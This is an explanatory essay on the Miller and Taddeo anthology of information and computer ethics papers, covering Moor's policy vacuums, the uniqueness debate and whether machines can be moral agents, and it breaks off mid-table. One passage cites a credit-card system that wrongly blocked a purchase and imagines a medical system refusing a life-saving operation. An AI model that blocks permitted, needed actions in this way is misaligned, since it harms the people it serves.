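# "The Ethics of Information Technologies", the anthology edited by Keith W. Miller and Mariarosaria Taddeo

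## What the book contains and how it was put together

*The Ethics of Information Technologies* (2016) is an anthology in which Keith W. Miller, a computer scientist, and Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher, bring together 35 papers on the moral problems that computers and digital information raise. All the papers had appeared before, the oldest in 1985 and the newest in 2013. They cover privacy, software quality, computer games, hacking and warfare. Several contributors ask whether a machine can do wrong, and who should be held responsible for the harm if it can't.

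The book is one of eight volumes in *The Library of Essays on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2017), a 4,220-page set for lecturers, scholars, students and libraries. The other seven cover robots, medicine, sport and human enhancement, biotechnology, nanotechnology and geoengineering, military technology, and law and governance. The general editor, Wendell Wallach, is a lecturer and consultant at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics.

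Work on the series began at Ashgate, a British academic publisher, and finished at Routledge. In the summer of 2015 Ashgate announced its sale to Informa, the group that owns Taylor & Francis and with it the Routledge imprint, in a notice that the blog Progressive Geographies reposted as *Ashgate acquired by Informa* (2015). The project was well advanced by then. Routledge gives May 2015 as the date of the series' volume on military technology. Miller and Taddeo were also already drafting: Taddeo's *Ethics and Information Technologies* (2016), a preprint of the introduction that she wrote with Miller, has a web reference with a retrieval date of 9 January 2015. (A preprint is a version that scholars post online ahead of publication.)

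Routledge published the 504-page hardback on 16 November 2016 but gave it a copyright date of 2017, so library catalogues list it as Miller and Taddeo (2017). The bookseller Wildy charges £345 for either the e-book or the hardback, which Routledge prints to order. At just under £10 a paper, a university library might buy it, but few students would, although the publisher's description names both students and lecturers as the intended readers.

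### The field and its terms

Miller and Taddeo call their field information and computer ethics, the study of moral problems that computers and digital information raise. The older name, computer ethics, has had more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* describes one as the use of traditional theories, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, on cases that involve computers, and another as a kind of professional ethics, in which people who build computer systems apply codes of conduct to their own work. The anthology includes both. Shannon Vallor's paper on social networks draws on virtue ethics, while Ronald Anderson and three co-authors use a professional code to work through cases.

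Much of the argument in the book depends on what "agent" means. An artificial agent is a program or machine that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step human direction, such as a program that trades shares while its owner sleeps. A moral agent is a being whose own actions can be right or wrong, such as an adult human. A tree that falls on a passer-by causes harm but does nothing wrong, so it is not a moral agent. The trading program is harder to classify because philosophers disagree on whether a moral agent must also have a mind and bear responsibility for what it does. The answer largely settles whether any artificial agent could be a moral agent.

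### The editors

Miller came to ethics from software testing. According to the University of Illinois Springfield's *Professor Keith Miller studies computer ethics and robots* (2010), he used mathematics to calculate how likely programs were to crash, kept facing the question "How good is good enough?", and turned to philosophy because mathematics alone couldn't answer it. In *Keith Miller Professional Experiences*, Miller lists ten years as a software engineering consultant at a NASA research centre, twenty as a professor of computer science at Springfield, and a chair at the University of Missouri–St. Louis since 2013.

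Taddeo wrote her doctorate at Padua on trust in distributed artificial systems, then worked on information warfare, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*. She was a researcher at that institute when the anthology came out and is now its professor of digital ethics and defence technologies. Her later books include *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024).

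### The 35 essays

The table follows the printed order and gives the question each contributor takes up. Machine ethics, the subject of several papers in Part II, is the project of making machines behave ethically and the study of whether that is possible and desirable. In value-sensitive design, the main subject of Part IV, designers build moral values such as privacy or autonomy into a product from the start. The ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body.

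| Part | Author and year | Question |
|---|---|---|
| I. History and theoretical foundation | Moor 1985 | What is computer ethics, and why does anyone need it? |
| | Bynum and Rogerson 1996 | What would a global information ethics involve? |
| | Tavani 2001 | Where does the field stand as philosophy? |
| | Bynum 2010 | Where did the field come from? |
| | Floridi 2013 | Can many negligible acts add up to good or evil? |
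| II. Ethics and computer artifacts | Johnson 2006 | Can a computer system be a moral agent? |
| | Allen, Wallach and Smit 2006 | Why pursue machine ethics at all? |
| | Anderson and Anderson 2007 | How could a machine act on ethical principles? |
| | Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf 2008 | Does a designer answer for a program that rewrites itself? |
| | Koscher and colleagues 2010 | How secure are the computers in a modern car? |
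| | Ad Hoc Committee for Responsible Computing 2010 | Who is responsible for what computing devices do? |
| III. Privacy and anonymity | Nissenbaum 1998 | Do people have a claim to privacy in public? |
| | Tavani and Grodzinsky 2002 | Who bears responsibility for cyberstalking? |
| | Lü Yao-Huai 2005 | What does privacy mean in contemporary China? |
| | Van den Hoven and Vermaas 2007 | How would tiny chips and tags threaten privacy? |
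| | Murata and Orito 2008 | How does a right to information privacy look from Japan? |
| | Zimmer 2010 | May researchers use Facebook data because it is "already public"? |
| | Serracino-Inglott 2013 | Is the hacker group Anonymous a band of vigilantes, and can it justify its acts? |
| IV. Well-being and technology design | Weckert 2002 | What problems come with very small computers? |
| | Reynolds and Picard 2004 | When may a display adapt to its user's emotions? |
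| | Friedman, Kahn and Borning 2006 | How can designers account for human values? |
| | Turilli 2007 | How can ethical principles become design requirements? |
| | Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits 2009 | What does value-sensitive design demand? |
| V. Education and professional ethics | Gotterbarn 1992 | What is computer ethics good for, and how do people misuse it? |
| | Anderson, Johnson, Gotterbarn and Perrolle 1993 | How does the ACM's code apply to actual decisions? |
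| | Nissenbaum 1994 | Why is accountability so hard to keep in computing? |
| | Collins, Miller, Spielman and Wherry 1994 | How good must software be? |
| | Martin and Weltz 1999 | How can teachers move students from awareness to action? |
| | Trauth 2002 | What explains women's position in the IT profession? |
| VI. Social interactions and computer games | Brey 1999 | What can be immoral in virtual reality? |
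| | Ess and Sudweeks 2005 | How does culture shape communication online? |
| | Sicart 2005 | How does virtue ethics apply to games and players? |
| | Himma 2007 | What is information overload, and why is it harmful? |
| | Vallor 2010 | How do social networks affect their users' virtues? |
| | Taddeo 2012 | What is information warfare, and which rules should govern it? |

Just over half of the papers in the book, 18 in all, date from 2005 to 2010. Eight papers come from the 1990s and eight from 2010 or later. James Moor's paper, from 1985, is the only one from the 1980s, and the next oldest is Donald Gotterbarn's, from 1992.

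The book also leans towards one journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*, where ten of its papers first appeared. One of them, Philip Brey's on virtual reality, was in the journal's first issue in 1999. None of the ten is in Part V, on education and professional ethics, which draws instead on periodicals for people who build software. Three of the papers in that part come from the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Two of these, Helen Nissenbaum's on accountability and one Miller wrote with W. R. Collins and others, ran back to back in the same 1994 issue.

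Miller and Taddeo also included some of their own work. Miller co-wrote two papers and chaired the committee that produced the rules on responsibility at the end of Part II. Taddeo's essay on information warfare closes the book. Wallach, the series editor, co-wrote another paper, so the three editors contributed to five of the 35 pieces. Judging by the publications that Miller lists in *Keith Miller Book Contributions and Web Collections*, six more papers have at least one author who had already written with him. These earlier co-authors include Moor and Deborah Johnson. Such overlap is unsurprising in so small a field, and most of these people would appear in anyone's anthology, but the selection was still made by insiders.

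Some of the papers were already easy to find in a library. Routledge's contents list for *Computer Ethics*, an anthology that John Weckert edited for Ashgate in 2007, includes both of Nissenbaum's papers and the one on the ACM code. *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (Wallach and Asaro 2017), the companion volume on robots, also reprints this book's paper by Michael and Susan Anderson, so a library that buys the whole set will get that paper twice.

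### The editors' reasons

In the preprint, Taddeo and Miller say they collected "some of the most influential papers" of the past three decades, ones that future researchers ought to take into account. They concede that no such collection could be complete and describe theirs as "a sampling of important voices". They also don't want readers to infer that the field has a consensus approach, and they don't expect it ever to have one.

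The editors offer no measure of influence, such as citation counts, and influence can't have been the test for the newest papers. Luciano Floridi's and Philip Serracino-Inglott's essays came out in 2013, little more than a year before the editors were working on their introduction. The editors included Lü Yao-Huai's paper on China and Kiyoshi Murata and Yohko Orito's on Japan because ideas of privacy vary with culture, though they acknowledge that two papers cannot represent every non-Western view. They also used the anthology to remember two colleagues, Serracino-Inglott and Carson Reynolds, who both died in 2013 at the age of 37.

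Taddeo and Miller divide the book into six parts but say they are sceptical of any scheme for organising the field, because its problems overlap. They argue, for instance, that nobody can analyse information warfare well without considering the moral status of autonomous artificial agents. Their own arrangement illustrates the difficulty, since the warfare essay is in the part on social interactions and computer games, four parts away from the papers on artificial agents. Within each part the papers run in order of date, so a reader can follow a debate as it developed.

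### Where the draft introduction and the printed book differ

The preprint does not fully match the printed contents. In it, Taddeo and Miller cite Terrell Bynum's 2008 chapter on milestones in the field's history, but the book contains his 2010 chapter on the field's historical roots. They cite Herman Tavani's 2002 article on whether computer ethics has problems of its own, but the book contains his 2001 survey of the field. They do not cite the Floridi paper in the book, on how morally negligible acts combine into large effects, but they do cite several of his other works, including a 2002 article on the digital divide.

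Some of this may be loose referencing. The editors describe the right Gotterbarn paper in the text but cite a different one in the reference list. They seem to have changed their minds, though, about which Floridi paper to include. They write that Part I ends with Bynum's history, whereas in the printed book it ends with Floridi's paper. If they had first meant to reprint Floridi's 2002 article, their chronological order would have put Bynum last, as they describe.

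The preprint does not mention Weckert's "Lilliputian computer ethics", although that paper opens Part IV. It refers briefly to the paper by Karl Koscher and ten colleagues as if it were about self-driving cars, but they tested the security of an ordinary car's computers against attack. The editors may have corrected these slips before the book went to print.

The publisher's description lists online trust among the subjects that the volume covers, but no paper in the contents list is about it. The list of subjects seems to have come from the editors, since the same seven appear in the same order near the start of the preprint. In a later footnote, Taddeo and Miller explain that for reasons of space they "could not add any paper concerned with trust online and e-trust", and they refer readers to two special issues of journals. Taddeo, who wrote her doctorate on online trust, edited one of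 these issues and co-edited the other with Floridi.

There is little evidence of the book's use. The Universidad del Azuay in Ecuador keeps a copy of the preprint on its ethics website, so someone there may have taught from it. The copy's cover sheet, from the academic network ResearchGate, shows 2,427 reads and one citation.

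## How the editors define the field

Miller and Taddeo open the anthology with James Moor's 1985 paper and use its vocabulary in their introduction. In the preprint, they write that many scholars date the field to this paper and that the gaps Moor described have since become pressing.

### Moor's argument

In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor argues that computers differ from other machines in what he calls logical malleability. People can shape a computer to do anything that they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. The same computer can work out a payroll and count votes because its internal states can stand for anything, whereas a loom can only weave. Moor doesn't think computers are distinctive for being cheap and plentiful, since pencils are too, or for getting smaller, faster and easier to use, since electric can openers are doing the same.

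Since logic applies everywhere, Moor expects computers to spread everywhere, in two stages. At first people use them for familiar jobs and ask how well they do those jobs. Later the computer becomes part of the activity, and people have to ask what the activity is. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to announce the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. The computers could count well enough, but Moor worried about whether an election is fair if some people know the outcome before they vote.

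Moor calls this kind of gap a policy vacuum. Computers give people new choices, and either no policy covers those choices or the existing policies seem inadequate. Moor thinks a philosopher usually can't fill the gap just by applying an existing moral theory, because a conceptual muddle often underlies the vacuum, and nobody is sure what kind of thing the policy is about.

Moor illustrates this with the protection of computer programs. Suppose a legislature is deciding who may copy a program. If a program is like an idea or an algorithm, perhaps nobody can own it, and anyone may copy it. If it is the expression of an idea, as a novel is, copyright traditionally protects it. If it is a process, like a method for hardening rubber, a patent traditionally does. A rival who saw what a program did and wrote fresh code to do the same thing would generally be safe under copyright, but perhaps not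 under a patent. He adds that choosing among these views partly settles what the facts are, since it determines when two programs count as the same program.

Moor leaves the question open, but Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, recounts how policy makers settled it by first applying copyright to software and later applying patent law to some types of it. In her view there was no existing right answer for them to find, and they "made computer software what it is by deciding how to treat it". This is awkward for Moor, who wants the concept clarified before the policy is written, because with software the two happened together. Johnson warns that people often make moral decisions while believing they are only clarifying terms.

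Moor does not treat every wrong involving a computer as a problem for computer ethics. A burglar who steals office computers commits ordinary theft, and both the situation and the rule are clear. Moor also offers a separate argument for readers who may not share his vision of a computer revolution. Most of what a computer does is invisible to the people who rely on it. A bank programmer can divert to his own account the fractions of a cent left over when interest is rounded. An airline can build a bias into a booking system, as American Airlines did with SABRE, which sometimes suggested an American flight when a better one was available. Even an honest programmer has to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically and how many to show at once. Some calculations are too long for anyone to check by hand, so people need a policy on when to trust them.

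### The uniqueness debate

Moor says that computers raise "some special ethical issues". Herman Tavani later named the dispute over how special they are the uniqueness debate. Taddeo and Miller describe two camps in the preprint. Deborah Johnson and Miller himself see no radical change, and those who agree with them look for workable solutions case by case. According to Taddeo and Miller, Moor and Luciano Floridi hold that the problems are radically new and that philosophers must redefine concepts as basic as good and evil.

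The papers overlap more than this division suggests. Moor's essay relies on general ethics for what is good, what rights people have and what an impartial view would be, and does not call for redefining good and evil. Johnson accepts that there are policy vacuums and conceptual muddles. She criticises the "traditionalist" who would carry old rules over to new machines, because someone first has to decide which old rule is the right one. An email, for example, could be compared to a postcard, a letter or a phone call, and people expect different degrees of privacy from each.

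Johnson proposes that computing produces "new species of traditional moral issues". The issues are familiar (property, privacy, harm), but computing gives them features that the old rules did not anticipate. Someone alone in a room can now release a virus with a few keystrokes and disrupt thousands of lives. Because this is a way of harming people, it needs no new moral theory, though it may well need a new rule. The editors represent her view with a sentence about "new versions of standard moral problems", which is close enough in meaning but does not appear in the essay they cite. On this evidence, Johnson and Moor differ mainly in emphasis.

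Floridi disagrees with Johnson, but not in the way the editors suggest. In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) set out five positions, where the preprint has two, and they reject the radical one. They argue that nobody has produced a moral problem that is indisputably unique to computing, and that a unique topic would not by itself make a unique discipline. They also reject Johnson's position, which they call conservative. They object that it doesn't specify which moral theory to apply, and that a new species of moral problem might differ so much from earlier ones that none of the old theories would work. They also object that it leaves out the question of whether computing could contribute anything to ethics.

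The editors describe their own approach as "neither conservative nor radical". It rests on information ethics, Floridi's theory that everything that exists can be understood as a body of information and therefore deserves some minimal respect. Under this theory, damage to that information, which the editors call entropy, is a form of evil. Someone who wiped the only copy of a database would need a justification even if nobody would ever miss the data, although the justification might be easy to find.

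Johnson holds that ethical issues are always about human beings and their interests, harms and conflicts. Floridi and Sanders disagree. This disagreement is deeper than the one over novelty, and no fact about computers could settle it. A reader who shares Johnson's premise can admit that software is unlike anything before it and still see no need for a new theory, and some environmental philosophers rejected that premise before computers existed. Floridi and Sanders concede that information ethics is not immediately useful for specific problems, which is a considerable drawback in a field whose task, as Moor defines it, is to produce policies.

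The editors' own position is less clear. In the preprint they write, as "we", that attempts to fill policy vacuums will probably fail without a "fundamental rethinking of information and its importance to society". Two pages later they list Miller among those who see no radical change. The two statements are compatible if the rethinking is only the sort of conceptual clarification that Moor had in mind, since someone can find the concept of information muddled without wanting a new ethics. But the editors also say, citing Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution*, that people are constructing "a fundamentally new way in which we perceive ourselves and reality", which goes well beyond clarification. Taddeo may simply have written most of the preprint. Her name comes first on it, although Miller's comes first on the book, and by then she had edited two collections with Floridi.

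### Gotterbarn's profession and Bynum's history

Donald Gotterbarn wanted a much narrower field. The anthology's authors had long been arguing with one another. Gotterbarn's 1992 paper, "The use and abuse of computer ethics", began as a commentary on a talk the philosopher Terrell Bynum gave at a conference in Connecticut in August 1991. In *Teaching Computer Ethics*, the proceedings of the teaching sessions, Bynum, Maner and Fodor name Miller as the sessions' coordinator and include Moor's essay among the background readings.

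Gotterbarn objected to what Bynum called "pop" computer ethics, in which teachers collect dramatic stories of misuse to alert students to the dangers. In passages quoted by Floridi and Sanders, he called this approach dangerous to the values it should protect. He wanted a course to teach the responsibilities of the profession, its standards for non-technical questions, the relevant law, and the skills to prevent trouble. He saw no deep difference between computer ethics and the ethics of medicine or engineering. He also did not think philosophers had to teach it, and quoted Robert Fullinwider's remark that moral theory bears about the same relation to moral life as fluid mechanics does to milking a cow. In a 1991 paper he had gone further, arguing that the field makes sense only if it is limited to actions an individual computer professional can control.

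This view is attractive because people can act on it. A programmer who has too little time to test a product can look up what the profession expects. But the view is hard to apply to Moor's election example. Professional standards can require a programmer to make the projection accurate, but the decision to broadcast it before the polls close belongs to the network, or perhaps to the legislature. Floridi and Sanders similarly object that privacy and access to information concern everyone in a modern society, not only the people who write software. They add that a profession without any theory tends to take its standards from whatever its society currently accepts. The editors seem to agree that Gotterbarn described only part of the field. They put him in Part V, with the papers on education, and he fits neither of their two camps.

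In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000), Bynum starts four decades before Moor and credits Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, with founding the field. During the Second World War, Wiener helped develop an anti-aircraft gun that had to track a plane, calculate its likely path and pass the result to the part that fired. From this work he and his colleagues created cybernetics, the science of systems that use feedback to correct themselves. Wiener then turned to the consequences for society. Bynum treats Wiener's book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) as the foundation of the subject, because in it Wiener worked out how to identify the effects of information technology on values such as health, security and knowledge. The section titles in Bynum's *Milestones in the History of Information and Computer Ethics* run from Wiener through Walter Maner, Johnson, Moor and Gotterbarn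 to Floridi.

The choice of founder affects how the field's later disputes look. The anthology reprints Bynum's chapter from *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*. According to a review of the handbook in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the chapter says Wiener put animals, computers and even communities in one category and regarded the line between living and non-living things as a "pragmatic choice". The reviewer thinks this anticipates Floridi. Floridi's concern for all information looks like a return to the field's origins if the field starts with Wiener, but like a newcomer's unusual theory if it starts with Moor. The editors accept that Wiener came first but report that others largely ignored his ethical worries for more than a decade. He was at least a forerunner, but whether he counts as the founder depends on how much a founder needs followers.

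### Moor's pattern in the other parts of the book

If vacuums and muddles define the field, they should also appear in papers that are not about Moor. Helen Nissenbaum's 1998 paper on privacy in public is a promising example. The muddle is in the term "public information". On a traditional view, a woman has no privacy to lose when she parks her car, enters a clinic or buys a bottle of wine, because anyone on the street can see her. In a passage Taddeo and Miller quote, Nissenbaum clarifies that surveillance, data mining and the combining of records have changed what "public" means. A company with the right databases can reconstruct the woman's year from errands that a passer-by would see only one at a time. The policy that follows is that a right to privacy must include some protection in public.

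Nissenbaum's argument fits Moor's pattern, except that there was no policy vacuum. The old rule clearly allowed anyone to use public facts, and Nissenbaum thought it was wrong. Moor does allow for policies that "seem inadequate", but if that is enough, any rule with a critic leaves a vacuum, and the word no longer identifies anything special about computers. Nissenbaum's clarification is also hard to separate from her policy. Saying that combined records are not public in the old sense nearly amounts to saying that the law should protect them.

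Michael Zimmer's 2010 paper is about researchers who collected the Facebook profiles of a whole cohort of students at an American university and released the data in 2008. They tried to hide the university's identity, but others soon worked it out. The defence that the data was "already public" again confuses what "public" means. Zimmer answers that a profile can be visible to some people without its owner having offered it to everyone. He wants researchers to think about consent, students' expectations and proper anonymity before they begin, and he wants review boards to know more about social media.

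Here too, rules already existed, since universities had long required consent and review for research on people. But the researchers' reasons for sharing their data with other scholars conflicted with their duty to protect the students. Maner (1999), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, raises the possibility that practical problems arise mainly from such clashes between policies, in which case writing more policy would not resolve them. This limits Moor's scheme, because someone still has to decide which duty takes priority.

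Value-sensitive design fits the editors' definition less well. Taddeo and Miller introduce it with the history of the bicycle. Early makers built for sport and speed, with a front wheel much larger than the rear (the preprint reverses the two). When women and older people became customers, makers gave up some speed for comfort and safety. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning argue in their 2006 paper that designers should handle such choices deliberately. The confusion they attack is the belief that design is neutral, though that belief is more mistaken than confused. They clarify that a design supports some human values and hinders others. They then offer a method in which designers work out which values are at stake, study the people affected, and build and test the technology accordingly.

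Moor's definition is about policies for using computers, but designers have made most of these choices before anyone uses a product. Brey (2000) accepts Moor's aim but extends it from use to other practices, and he favours an approach that uncovers the norms already embedded in computer systems. Moor came close to this with SABRE, where the program was biased before any travel agent used it. However, he treated the bias as another matter for policy and said little about how to design a better system.

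Taddeo's 2012 essay on information warfare follows the pattern most closely. States can now attack one another through computer networks, perhaps without killing anyone or destroying a building, and it is unclear whether this counts as war. According to the preprint, Taddeo argues that the novelty of information warfare has opened a policy gap, which nobody can fill without first understanding what information warfare is. She therefore offers a conceptual analysis as groundwork for regulation, but she doesn't propose the policy itself. She took up just conduct two years later in a separate paper, "Just Information Warfare". The history of software gives some reason to doubt that regulation has to wait for such an analysis. Legislators and courts began to regulate programs without first agreeing on what a program was, and states may not wait for agreement about cyberattacks either.

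### The field in 2025

Taddeo has since defined the field again, with Floridi, in *A Companion to Digital Ethics*. Floridi and Taddeo (2025) describe digital ethics as the study of moral problems that relate to data, algorithms, hardware and infrastructure, and the practices that go with them. Data covers everything from collection to sharing. Algorithms include AI, artificial agents and robots, and practices include programming, hacking and professional codes. Moor identified problems by their form, as gaps in policy with a confusion behind them, whereas Floridi and Taddeo identify them by subject. A problem with data belongs to digital ethics even if everyone understands it and the rules are clear, so the burglary Moor excluded might count if the burglar stole the computers for their files.

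The *Companion* is also less neutral about theory. Taddeo and Miller expected no consensus, but Floridi and Taddeo argue that digital ethics is best developed as a "translational macroethics", an overall framework that avoids narrow approaches and leads to practical solutions. In 2002, Floridi and Sanders had wanted computer ethics to become a "macroethics", meaning a general moral theory rather than the ethics of one profession or field. Miller, who preferred to work case by case, has no chapter in the new book.

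The place of AI has changed too, by more than a simple count suggests. None of the anthology's 35 titles contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI", though four papers (about 11%), all in Part II, deal with artificial agents and machine ethics. Four consecutive chapters of the *Companion*'s 26 (about 15%) cover the debate on ethical principles for AI; fairness, accountability and transparency; the explainability of algorithms; and AI auditing. Other chapters, such as those on healthcare and content moderation, may well discuss AI, but their titles don't mention it. The publisher's description of Floridi and Taddeo's book lists artificial intelligence first among the challenges it covers.

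The questions have changed more than the share. Contributors to the anthology asked what a machine is and whether anyone could make it behave well. The chapter titles Floridi and Taddeo chose are mostly about what institutions should demand of the people who build and run such systems, as are the later chapters on platform governance, digital sovereignty and digital constitutionalism. Privacy and cyberwarfare each keep a chapter, and property, the subject of Moor's example, also has one. There is no chapter on computer games, professional ethics, or the question that opens Part II of the anthology, whether a computer system can be a moral agent.

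## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

In the first paper in Part II, Deborah Johnson argues that computers cannot be moral agents. The book leaves out the best-known statement of the opposite view, Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They hold that a program can be a moral agent without a mind or free will, even though nobody could sensibly blame it for anything.

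### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders start from the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. A collector, a mechanic and an economist may discuss the same car, but the collector asks about previous owners, the mechanic about the engine and the economist about running costs. They argue that the question of whether something is an agent has no answer until someone chooses a level of abstraction. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if experience can alter the rules by which it changes state.

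Their most useful example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that Donald Michie described in 1961, which learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them, so that Menace eventually stops losing.

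Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose its own moves but doesn't see it learn, so at that level it isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament also sees its play improve, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so Menace again doesn't count as an agent. Floridi and Sanders think the tournament view suits most modern software, because users can't read the code.

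This result is odd because Menace is the same device throughout, yet it counts as an agent partly because the observer can't see how it works. Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others, so the choice of level isn't arbitrary. But that still leaves a dispute over which purpose matters, and Johnson has a firm view about that.

On their account, an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, a human and a program, treating hospital patients. Both respond to new information and revise their methods as they go. One kills a patient and the other cures one, but an observer at the chosen level can't tell which agent is the human. People judge such agents by setting a limit that the agent's behaviour must respect. An email filter, for example, might count as good if it misfiles no more than a fixed percentage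 of messages.

Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an act if it is the source of the act, but responsible only if it also had the right sort of intentions, so that praise or blame makes sense. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is the source of something good, although for the dog it is a game. When a program causes harm, people should respond by modifying it, isolating it or deleting it without a backup. In ordinary English, an accountable person is one who has to explain their actions, which neither the dog nor the program can do. The conclusion is much less startling if "accountable" is read as "the source".

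### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), takes a standard philosophical account of human action and checks computers against it. The account has five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
3. The internal states cause the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
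5. The effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

She thinks computers meet the last four with little difficulty. Suppose a program sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine. The signal is an outward event, the program's internal states caused it, and it affects a person who could suffer harm.

The first condition is the obstacle for machines, and the part of it Johnson cares most about is the intending to act. In her example, John believes that Mary is about to do something terrible, wants to stop her, picks up a gun and shoots. Jack has the same beliefs and desires and a gun within reach, but he does nothing. Only John formed an intending to act, and Johnson traces the difference to their freedom. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but she thinks morality makes no sense without it.

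A defender of machine agency might answer that some computers are unpredictable too. Neural networks, for instance, learn to behave in ways their programmers can't follow. Johnson replies that such systems may be free in some sense, but that nobody can know whether it is the sense that matters morally.

Johnson calls a computer a moral entity rather than a moral agent. Unlike a rock, it matters morally because of how people designed it and use it. A designer builds a search engine to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and it is ready to do so whenever a user types something. Johnson calls this readiness the system's intentionality, which comes from the designer's intentions and is activated by the user's. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the artifact and the user all contribute to the action, and she wants moral evaluation to cover all three.

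Johnson's main example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody was operating the mine or intended to kill that child, but she denies that the mine acted alone or went off as blindly as a rock falls. A designer made it to explode under pressure from any source, and soldiers chose to put it in that field. Their intentions explain why it was there and why it went off.

Johnson then considers a program that learns. It searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and works out from experience which methods succeed, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it operates. Johnson thinks the learning makes no difference to the program's agency, because it "learns as it was programmed to learn". But she does judge the people behind it differently, because they have taken a risk by releasing something they don't fully understand.

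The worm is a convenient example for Johnson because it gets better at a task somebody gave it and never acquires a new one. The designer's intentions explain its aim as completely as they explain the landmine's. They would explain much less about a system that developed aims its designer never intended. Johnson could still call releasing such a system reckless, but she could hardly say that designer, artifact and user "acted as one".

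### How much depends on free will

Johnson argues that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom, and concludes that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. But this ignorance supports only a weaker conclusion, that nobody yet has good reason to call them agents. She also denies that computers have mental states, and says that even if they had them, they would still not intend to act.

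The human side of the comparison is also open to doubt. A determinist would say that something else must separate John from Jack, perhaps temperament or a bad night's sleep, and that a full enough description would leave nothing unexplained. If so, people don't have the freedom Johnson describes, and they fail her first condition just as computers do. Many philosophers avoid this result by calling a choice free when it comes from a person's own reasons, whatever caused those reasons. On this view people can be free even if determinism is true, but machines might be free too. To rule that out, someone would have to show that a machine can't have reasons of its own, which is a different argument from Johnson's.

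Thomas Powers, who had developed the five conditions with Johnson, defended machine agency in 2013 on similar grounds. He kept the traditional idea that an agent's intentional states must cause its actions, and argued that computers can have such states without being conscious or intelligent. This meets a large part of the first condition, but it would not satisfy Johnson unless he also showed that such states arise from freedom, or that they don't need to.

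Floridi and Sanders lower the standard for freedom as well. They say an artificial agent is free enough if it could have acted differently. They also deny that it needs intentions, because intentions bear on responsibility, not on who or what was the source of an action. Johnson objects that a level of abstraction is irrelevant to moral agency if it hides the people who design and use the machine. She thinks that calling the machine an agent encourages the belief that technology develops by its own logic, beyond anyone's control.

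This objection doesn't depend on free will. Even a determinist can agree that soldiers laid the mine and that it would be a mistake to investigate the death without asking about them. The objection is a reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it can't show that no machine is one. Despite their different conclusions, both sides think that computers matter morally, and neither thinks that anyone should blame a computer.

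### Reasons to build ethical machines

James Moor later sorted machines into four kinds, which Formosa and Ryan illustrate with everyday cases in *Making Moral Machines*. A kettle that can burn someone has an ethical impact. A cash machine that always pays out the right sum is implicitly ethical, because its designers made it behave as an honest clerk would. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations in some form and uses them to decide what to do. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Johnson's argument applies only to full ethical agents, so engineers could accept it and still try to build explicit ones.

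In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) want artificial agents to act "as if" they were moral agents, and they put off the question of whether any machine could really be one. They disagree among themselves about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind.

"Why Machine Ethics?", by Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit, begins with driverless trains, which the London Underground first tested in 1964. As a rail network grows more complicated, a computer is more likely to have to steer an out-of-control train towards either five workers or one child. Most of the paper's cases are more ordinary. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card. When he finally tried to buy fuel with it, the company's computer had flagged his account as suspicious. A phone call solved the problem, but Allen, Wallach and Smit ask how people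 would feel if a medical system refused a life-saving operation in the same way.

Allen and colleagues argue for machine ethics mainly because computer systems are so complex. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to a system, different companies supply the parts, and no single person can predict how the whole will react to something new. They argue that careful design is therefore not enough, and that the system itself must be able to assess whether its options are acceptable. They also expect the public to trust such machines more, and philosophers to learn from trying to make moral theories precise enough to program.

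Allen and colleagues' argument from complexity is less conclusive than they make it sound. An ethical component is one more part in a system that nobody fully understands, and it could interact badly with the rest. They do say that if people can't build or manage ethical machines well, human beings should intervene more.

### A program that learned a rule of medical ethics

*Machine Ethics* (2007), by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes an explicit ethical agent that they built. They work with prima facie duties, which people should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides them. Such a theory is weak because it doesn't specify which duty takes priority in a conflict, and the Andersons wanted to use a computer to find out.

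They chose a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

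Suppose a patient confused by strong painkillers refuses an antibiotic, and going without it would probably do serious harm. The scores might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Duty | Try again | Accept refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
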